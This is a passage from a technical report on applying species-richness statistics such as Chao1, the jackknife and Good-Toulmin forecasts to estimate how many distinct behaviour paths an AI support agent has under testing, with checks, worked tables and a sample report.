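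The second phase covered detecting changes in behaviour. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needed 22 trials on average, where a fixed design used 100. Comparing detailed measurements of each run detected differences in 86 per cent of cases, while comparing pass rates detected none, because every agent passed every trial. Bhardwaj did not deliberately make any agent worse and leaves such experiments to a later version. These results support the idea that traces contain more information than pass-or-fail outcomes, but they do not test Chao1.

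He also proposes that test suites with higher coverage find more faults, and cites the first phase as support. The results from that phase include no fault counts, so the link is still a hypothesis for agents.

Bhardwaj varies the temperature and random seed between trials so that cached responses don't make runs look alike. Changing the seed is harmless, but changing the temperature changes the probability of each path, as in the toy example of the support agent's first action. A Chao1 estimate from these trials would therefore describe the agent's behavior across all the temperatures used, which may include rare paths that the deployed agent almost never takes.

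#### A coarser path in the documentation

The project's documentation (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Coverage Model*) defines a path differently from the technical report, as the ordered sequence of action types, such as a model response, a tool call, another response and another tool call. This leaves out the names of the tools. If an agent alternates between responses and single tool calls, its path records only how many calls it made. Such an agent, with ten tools and at most ten calls, has eleven possible paths but more than ten billion possible sequences of tool names. A run that looks up an order, refunds it and sends a confirmation follows the same path as one that looks up an order, deletes the customer's account and sends a confirmation.

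A sample report in the documentation gives path coverage for 50 traces as "65% (13/20 paths)", without explaining where the 20 comes from. With 13 observed paths, the technical report's formula cannot give a total that rounds to 20, whatever the numbers of singletons and doubletons. The bias-corrected form can, for example with seven singletons and two doubletons. The sample also gives state coverage as 18 out of 25, or 72 per cent, whereas the exponential formula with λ = 25 would give 51 per cent. The figures may be only illustrative, but a reader needs the definition of a path, the formula, and the values of f1 and f2 before relying on a coverage percentage. Bhardwaj lists the five coverage measures on the package's download page but gives no estimates there either.

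### Which fuzzing results apply to agents

False peaks are likely to occur with agents too, because they require only a long tail of rare behaviours, which agents have whenever several unlikely events can combine. The simulation by Liyanage and colleagues involved no guidance from earlier results, so it suggests that estimates made early in testing will be too low even when drawing an agent's test tasks at random has removed adaptive bias.

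Most agent tests will be at that early stage. In the simulation, the estimators became accurate only when ten times as much testing would have revealed nearly everything. For the agent with 64 paths, going from 200 runs to 2,000 raises the number of observed paths from about 21 to only 40, so 200 runs are far too few. With a few hundred runs, a tester can expect accurate estimates only for an agent, or an abstraction, with few rare paths. Tool sets may be such an abstraction, and the five small programs are a better comparison for them than ffmpeg.

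The jackknife's lead over Chao1 may be smaller for an agent's paths. Part of that lead probably came from blocks that appear in groups. An agent's states also appear in groups, but its paths do not, because each run follows exactly one path. A tester therefore has more reason to prefer the jackknife when counting states than when counting paths. The choice of estimator matters little when most rare paths are still unseen. For the 64-path agent after 200 runs, the expected counts give 29 paths with the first-order jackknife, 30 with Chao1 and 33 with the second-order jackknife.

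Some of the errors Böhme observed came from the way a fuzzer works. In the first minute, Chao1's estimate of the total for the JSON reader was about seven times the reference value, partly because the fuzzer was still going through its starting inputs in sequence and some were much more productive than others. An agent tester can avoid this by running the tasks in random order. The sudden jumps are harder to avoid. An agent may have a whole set of tools that it can use only after a manager approves a request, and if no test run gets that approval, the counts contain no information about the paths that follow it.

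## Checking and reporting an estimate for one agent

An agent tester can rarely afford to keep testing until an estimate proves right or wrong, but several cheaper checks can expose a bad one. They fit into a procedure of seven steps:

1. State the task population. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, list what must stay fixed before anyone can speak of "the" failures of a deployed system: the mix of inputs, their format, the kind of user, the knowledge source, the standard for an acceptable result, the policy rules, the length of the workflow and the period. If one of these changes enough to make different failures possible, the old estimate no longer applies.
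2. Fix the abstraction before looking at any results, preferably as code that labels each trace without reference to the others.
3. Choose the sampling unit. It should be large enough to contain whatever makes runs resemble one another.
4. Decide on the number of runs, then make them in random order, restoring the environment each time.
5. Compute the observed number, f1, f2, Chao1 with its interval, and the missing mass.
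6. Check the estimate.
7. Report the figures together with the choices made in steps 1 to 4 and the result of every check, including those that failed.

### Forecasting the next batch

In the forecast check, the tester records a prediction of how many new paths a further batch of runs will show, then makes the runs and compares the prediction with the result. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends this kind of comparison for studying how well a method extrapolates.

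The Shen-Chao-Lin estimator, which he used to forecast a fuzzer's discoveries, predicts 13.1 new paths in the next 200 runs of the running example. It treats the 27 estimated unseen paths as equally likely. Together they have about a 9 per cent chance of appearing in any one run, so each has about a 0.33 per cent chance, and about half of them should turn up in 200 runs. A forecast of all 27 would be too high. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* gives an example in which a language model answered one question fifteen times, and Chao's estimator overestimated how many new meanings would appear in a limited number of further answers.

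To judge whether the result is close enough, the tester needs a margin. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, derives one for the older forecast by Good and Toulmin, which does not assume equally likely unseen paths. Let λ be the average number of times a path occurs in n runs. The probability that it is absent from those runs but appears in the next t × n is

e^−λ × (1 − e^−tλ) = e^−λ × (tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …).

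Since e^−λ × λ^i / i! is the probability of seeing the path exactly i times, adding up over all paths gives

new paths = t × f1 − t² × f2 + t³ × f3 − t⁴ × f4 + …

This formula uses every count, including those of the common paths. Suppose the nine common paths in the running example occurred 54, 26, 19, 13, 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 times. For 200 further runs, t is 1 and the forecast is 12 new paths. Eriksson's variance is the forecast plus the sum of t^(2i) × f_i over all the counts, which is 12 + 40 = 52 here. The 95 per cent range is therefore 12 ± 14, or 0 to 26 new paths. For 100 further runs, the forecast is 7.9 and the range is 1 to 15. These ranges are approximate at this sample size. Finding more new paths than the upper end of the range would suggest that the agent or the tasks changed between batches. Finding none in 100 further runs would also be suspicious, and might mean that a cache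 was replaying old responses.

Suppose the tester makes the 200 runs and finds 14 new paths. The forecast was good, but this says little about the total, because very different assumptions lead to nearly the same forecast for the next 200 runs:

| Further runs | Unseen paths equally likely | Logarithmic growth | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 200 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 25.6 |
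| 1,800 | 26.8 | 41.4 | 72.7 |

The logarithmic column adds f1 new paths each time the number of runs grows by a factor of e, as in the fuzzing campaigns with false peaks. The power-law column uses the formula observed × ((1 + t)^(f1/observed) − 1), which Eriksson analyses. Only the first column has a ceiling, which is 27 unseen paths. Finding 14 new paths is consistent with all three columns.

The same forecasts apply to states, but Eriksson has no satisfactory margin of error for cases where many states appear together. As a rule of thumb, the dependence between states is negligible if the number of pairs that first appeared in the same run is small compared with the number of states found.

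### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Good and Toulmin's formula works for a further batch no larger than the original sample. For a larger batch, t is greater than 1 and its powers grow without limit, so the terms for the most common paths dominate the sum. In the running example, the formula forecasts −164 new paths for 220 further runs. For 400 further runs, the path that occurred 54 times contributes −2^54, and the forecast is about −18 quadrillion.

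Orlitsky and colleagues stabilized the series by cutting it off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, which shrinks the later terms. Their recommended version forecasts about 24 new paths in 400 further runs. They proved that such forecasts can extend to a number of further runs proportional to n log n, where n is the number of original runs, and that no method can extend further for every possible distribution.

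The theorem doesn't guarantee that 200 runs can reliably forecast the next thousand, even though the logarithm of 200 is 5.3, because it describes only how the range grows with n and leaves a constant factor open. If we ignore that constant, the error bound for 400 further runs is about 75 paths, three times the forecast. Forecasts from real data are often more accurate than the worst case. In a survey of bacteria on human skin, with 1,221 specimens of 182 types, a random fifth of the specimens was enough for a reasonably accurate forecast of the rest. However, that result is an average over 100 random draws, and a tester has only one sample.

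Eriksson's own estimator can forecast further ahead. From samples of about 1,000, its nominal 95 per cent ranges contained the true number of new species in 94 to 96 per cent of simulations when the second sample was twice as large as the first. When the second sample was five times as large, the ranges did equally well on most distributions, but they contained the true number in only 78 per cent of simulations when all 5,000 species were equally common. A tester with a few hundred runs should not plan on forecasting much beyond a doubling.

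### Does the estimate keep climbing?

An estimate of the total should stop rising once there are enough runs. To see whether it has, the tester recomputes it for smaller samples taken at random from the log and for larger ones as runs accumulate. Suppose the 400 runs together contain 54 paths, with 22 singletons and 8 doubletons:

| Runs | Observed paths | f1 | f2 | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (average of random halves) | 28.8 | 14.7 | 5.2 | about 50 |
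| 200 | 40 | 18 | 6 | 66.9 |
| 400 | 54 | 22 | 8 | 84.2 |

Each doubling has raised the estimate by about 17 paths, with no sign of levelling off, so the agent fails this check even though it passed the forecast check. The estimate after 400 runs is still usable as a lower bound, with an interval of 64 to 141, but it will probably rise again with more runs. A flat curve would be more reassuring, but it would not be proof, because the estimates for gif2png were flat before fuzzing found more blocks.

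### Regrouping the runs

If runs are independent, the size of the sampling unit should hardly affect the estimate. The tester can group the first 200 runs, in order, into 40 batches of five and count how many batches contain each path. If no rare path occurs twice in the same batch, f1 and f2 stay the same and the estimate moves only from 66.9 to 66.3.

Now suppose that for four of the six doubletons, both runs fell in the same batch. Those paths become singletons, so f1 rises to 22, f2 falls to 2 and the estimate rises to 158. If runs were independent, each doubleton would have only a 2 per cent chance of falling in one batch, so four of six is very unlikely to be coincidence. A temporary outage or leftover memory is a more likely cause, and the tester should look for it before reporting any total.

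Liyanage and colleagues propose treating an estimator as reliable if the estimate from each grouping lies within the other's interval. The estimator fails this check here, because the new estimate of 158 lies outside the original interval of 48 to 126. In the mutation experiment that inspired the check, Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues found little or no evidence that any of twelve estimators could consistently predict the number of detectable faults in ten mature software projects (*Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants*).

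Böhme suggests another test for dependence, which counts turning points (values higher or lower than both their neighbours). The tester could apply it to the number of tokens in each run. A series of 200 unrelated values has 132 turning points on average, and a count outside roughly 120 to 144 suggests that neighbouring runs influence each other. The test detects effects between neighbouring runs better than it detects slow drift.

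### Reading the singletons

Someone should read the 18 singleton traces and use the written abstraction to assign each one to a path, without seeing the software's labels. If four of them turn out to belong to common paths, the estimate falls from 66.9 to 52.3, and the labelling code needs fixing.

Reading only the singletons would bias the correction, because it can find false singletons but not genuine ones that the software merged into a common path. The reader should therefore also check a random sample of the other runs. Suppose one of 30 runs sampled from the common paths actually followed a path of its own. At that rate, about five of all 146 would be singletons, and adding five singletons would bring the estimate to 89. One case in 30 is too little evidence to justify that correction, but it is a good reason to relabel all 146. If an abstraction produces 150 singletons, the reader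 can start with a random 30 of those as well.

### A simulated agent with known paths

None of these checks can find a mistake that affects every sample in the same way, such as code that drops runs ending in an error. To find such a mistake, the tester replaces the language model with a program that chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, and sends its traces through the same logging, labelling and counting code. The traces should include errors and realistic noise, such as timestamps and varied wording. The simulated agent should also have one tool it never calls, so that the tester can check that the software does not count paths through it.

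Checking the pipeline on two simulated agents is more informative than checking it on one. For an agent with 100 equally likely paths, estimates from 200 runs should centre near 100. For the agent with 64 paths from the earlier example, they should be far below 64. A pipeline that gives about 64 has a fault that happens to cancel the estimator's bias. For both agents, the average numbers of singletons and doubletons should match the expected counts calculated earlier.

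The simulation takes almost no computation, so the tester can repeat it a thousand times and calculate the three measures that Liyanage and colleagues plan to use for their generated programs: the average error, the spread of the estimates and the share of intervals that contain the true number. The true missing mass is also known in every simulation, so the tester can check estimates of it too. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) describes such a test on simulated populations of software bugs. The average estimate was slightly above the average true value at every sample size, as the theory predicts.

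### Comparing two versions of an agent

Suppose the developer updates the support agent's prompt and runs the new version 200 times on the same kinds of task. These runs produce 52 different paths, of which 32 appear once and 10 appear twice. The old version produced 40 paths, but they covered a larger share of its behaviour, so the two samples are not equally complete.

Two agents with equally likely paths show the problem. One has 50 paths and the other 100. After 100 runs each, a tester will have seen about 43 and 63 of them, which makes the second agent look only 1.5 times as varied. If the tester instead waits until each sample covers 87 per cent of the agent's runs, which takes 100 runs of the first and 201 of the second, the counts are 43 and 87, the correct ratio of two. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, therefore recommend comparing samples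 at equal sample coverage, using a slightly more accurate estimate than 1 − f1/n:

sample coverage = 1 − (f1/n) × (n − 1) × f1 / ((n − 1) × f1 + 2 × f2).

This gives coverage of 91 per cent for the old version and 84 per cent for the new one. To equalise coverage, the tester takes smaller and smaller random samples of the old version's runs until their average coverage falls to 84 per cent, at 88 runs. The R package *iNEXT* does this calculation and draws the curves.

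| Basis of comparison | Old version | New version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 runs each | 40 paths | 52 paths | 1.3 |
| Chao1 | 66.9 | 102.9 | 1.5 |
| 84 per cent sample coverage | 26.9 paths | 52 paths | 1.9 |

Comparing samples at equal size or equal coverage can reverse a ranking based on raw counts, as it does for the beetle surveys that Chao and Jost tabulate. A young forest yielded 140 species from 976 beetles, and an old forest yielded 112 species from 237. In random samples of 237 beetles, the young forest averages 70 species. At the old forest's coverage of 65 per cent, it averages only about 31, so by that measure the old forest is more than three times as rich.

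Chao1 underestimates the number of paths by different amounts for different agents, so it can rank them in the wrong order. After 200 runs, an agent with 35 equally likely paths has a Chao1 estimate of about 35, while the 64-path agent has one of about 30. Comparing the agents at equal coverage shows how many different paths a tester sees in each by the time the next run is equally unlikely to take a new one. Both samples have enough runs to estimate those numbers, but they don't show which agent has more paths in total either.

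### When to stop

Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer is part of the security certification of medical devices. The scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or what remaining risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided from experience. An agent tester can do better by deciding before testing begins what threshold to use and when to check it.

Suppose the missing mass must be below 10 per cent, and the tester checks this after 200 and 400 runs. The estimate after 200 runs is 9 per cent, which meets the requirement, but *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* recommends testing until the upper bound, not just the estimate, is below the tolerated risk. Because there are two checks, each should use a 97.5 per cent range to keep the overall chance of error near 5 per cent. That range is about 3 to 15 per cent after 200 runs and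 2 to 9 per cent after 400. Bhardwaj's three verdicts for pass rates (pass, fail and inconclusive) also work well here. The first check is inconclusive because its range extends above 10 per cent, and the second is a pass because its whole range is below 10 per cent.

A stricter threshold can be far more expensive to meet. Reducing the estimated missing mass from 5.5 per cent to 1 per cent takes about 940 further runs if the agent's unseen paths are equally likely, and about 6,700 if they follow a power law. At 5 to 15 dollars a run, the cost is between 4,700 and 100,000 dollars. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate a similar rise in the number of failures that must be examined to find new named categories of failure. If new categories appear in proportion to the logarithm of the number of failures examined, finding five more takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about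 220 times as many. They assume this logarithmic relationship without proving it, and point out that nobody has yet measured how discoveries grow within one fixed deployment. A tester who keeps the table of estimates at 100, 200 and 400 runs is collecting that kind of evidence.

### Old tasks or new ones

When a suite repeats each task several times, testers can also use the counts to estimate whether the next run is likely to reveal more new paths on an old task or a new one. In the earlier suite of ten tasks with 20 repeats each, another repeat of an old task would add about 0.004 new paths (f1/n, with singletons counted by run). A new task would add about four over its 20 runs (f1/t, with singletons counted by task), or 0.2 per run, which is fifty times as many. The same is probably true of most suites that repeat a few tasks many times, so their testers would do better to add tasks than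 repeats.

Extra repeats make more sense when the aim is to find failures that occur only occasionally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two models on 5,694 prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, first with five answers per prompt and then with 150 new ones. Five answers were enough to measure the overall rate of unsafe answers but far too few to identify the prompts that could produce them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50 to 7.54 per cent, while the number of prompts that produced at least one rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63 per cent, while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290.

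They then trained a program on the first five answers to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10 per cent of prompts it ranked most likely to fail contained 25.4 per cent of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7 per cent of Gemma's, compared with an expected 10 per cent for a random choice. A much simpler rule, choosing the prompts most similar in meaning to those that had already failed, did nearly as well. For the support agent, this rule would mean giving extra runs to complaints that resemble the ones it has mishandled.

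The method still missed about three-quarters or more of the failures, and Broadwater and Broadwater stress that a low score does not establish safety. Their experiments used single answers from two small models, and the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80 per cent of a sample. A failure in a long agent run may depend more on what the tools return than on the wording of the request. Runs chosen this way are also an adaptive sample, so the richness estimate must exclude them.

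### A sample report

For the support agent after 400 runs, the report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task population | Refund and delivery complaints in English, drawn at random from one month's requests, one run each |
| Agent | One dated model version, fixed prompt and settings, simulated payment service that never fails |
| Abstraction | Tool names in order, fixed before the first run |
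| Sampling unit | One run, with order database and memory restored each time |
| Runs | 400, in two planned batches of 200 |
| Observed paths | 54 (22 seen once, 8 seen twice) |
| Estimated paths, Chao1 | At least about 84 (interval for this lower bound: 64 to 141) |
| Path coverage | At most about 64 per cent, before allowing for chance |
| Missing mass | 5.5 per cent (2 to 9 per cent); guaranteed below 31 per cent with 95 per cent confidence |
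| Paths almost certainly seen | All with a probability of 1.8 per cent or more (95 per cent confidence) |
| Forecast check | Passed: 13 new paths forecast for the second batch, 14 found |
| Stability check | Failed: Chao1 rose from 50 to 67 to 84 as the runs doubled |
| Regrouping check | Passed: 84 by single runs and by batches of five |
| Singletons read by hand | All 22, no labelling errors; 30 runs on common paths, none misfiled |
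| Simulated agents | Results matched the expected counts for 100 equal paths and for 64 unequal ones |
| Missing mass below 10 per cent | Inconclusive after 200 runs, pass after 400 |

These figures do not support any of the following claims:

- The agent has no more than 141 paths.
- Testing has covered 94.5 per cent of the agent's possible paths.
- The agent's unseen paths are harmless, or its familiar ones always refund the right amount.
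- New paths will be equally rare when the payment service fails, the model changes or a customer tries to manipulate the agent.
- An agent with a Chao1 of 70 has fewer paths than this one.
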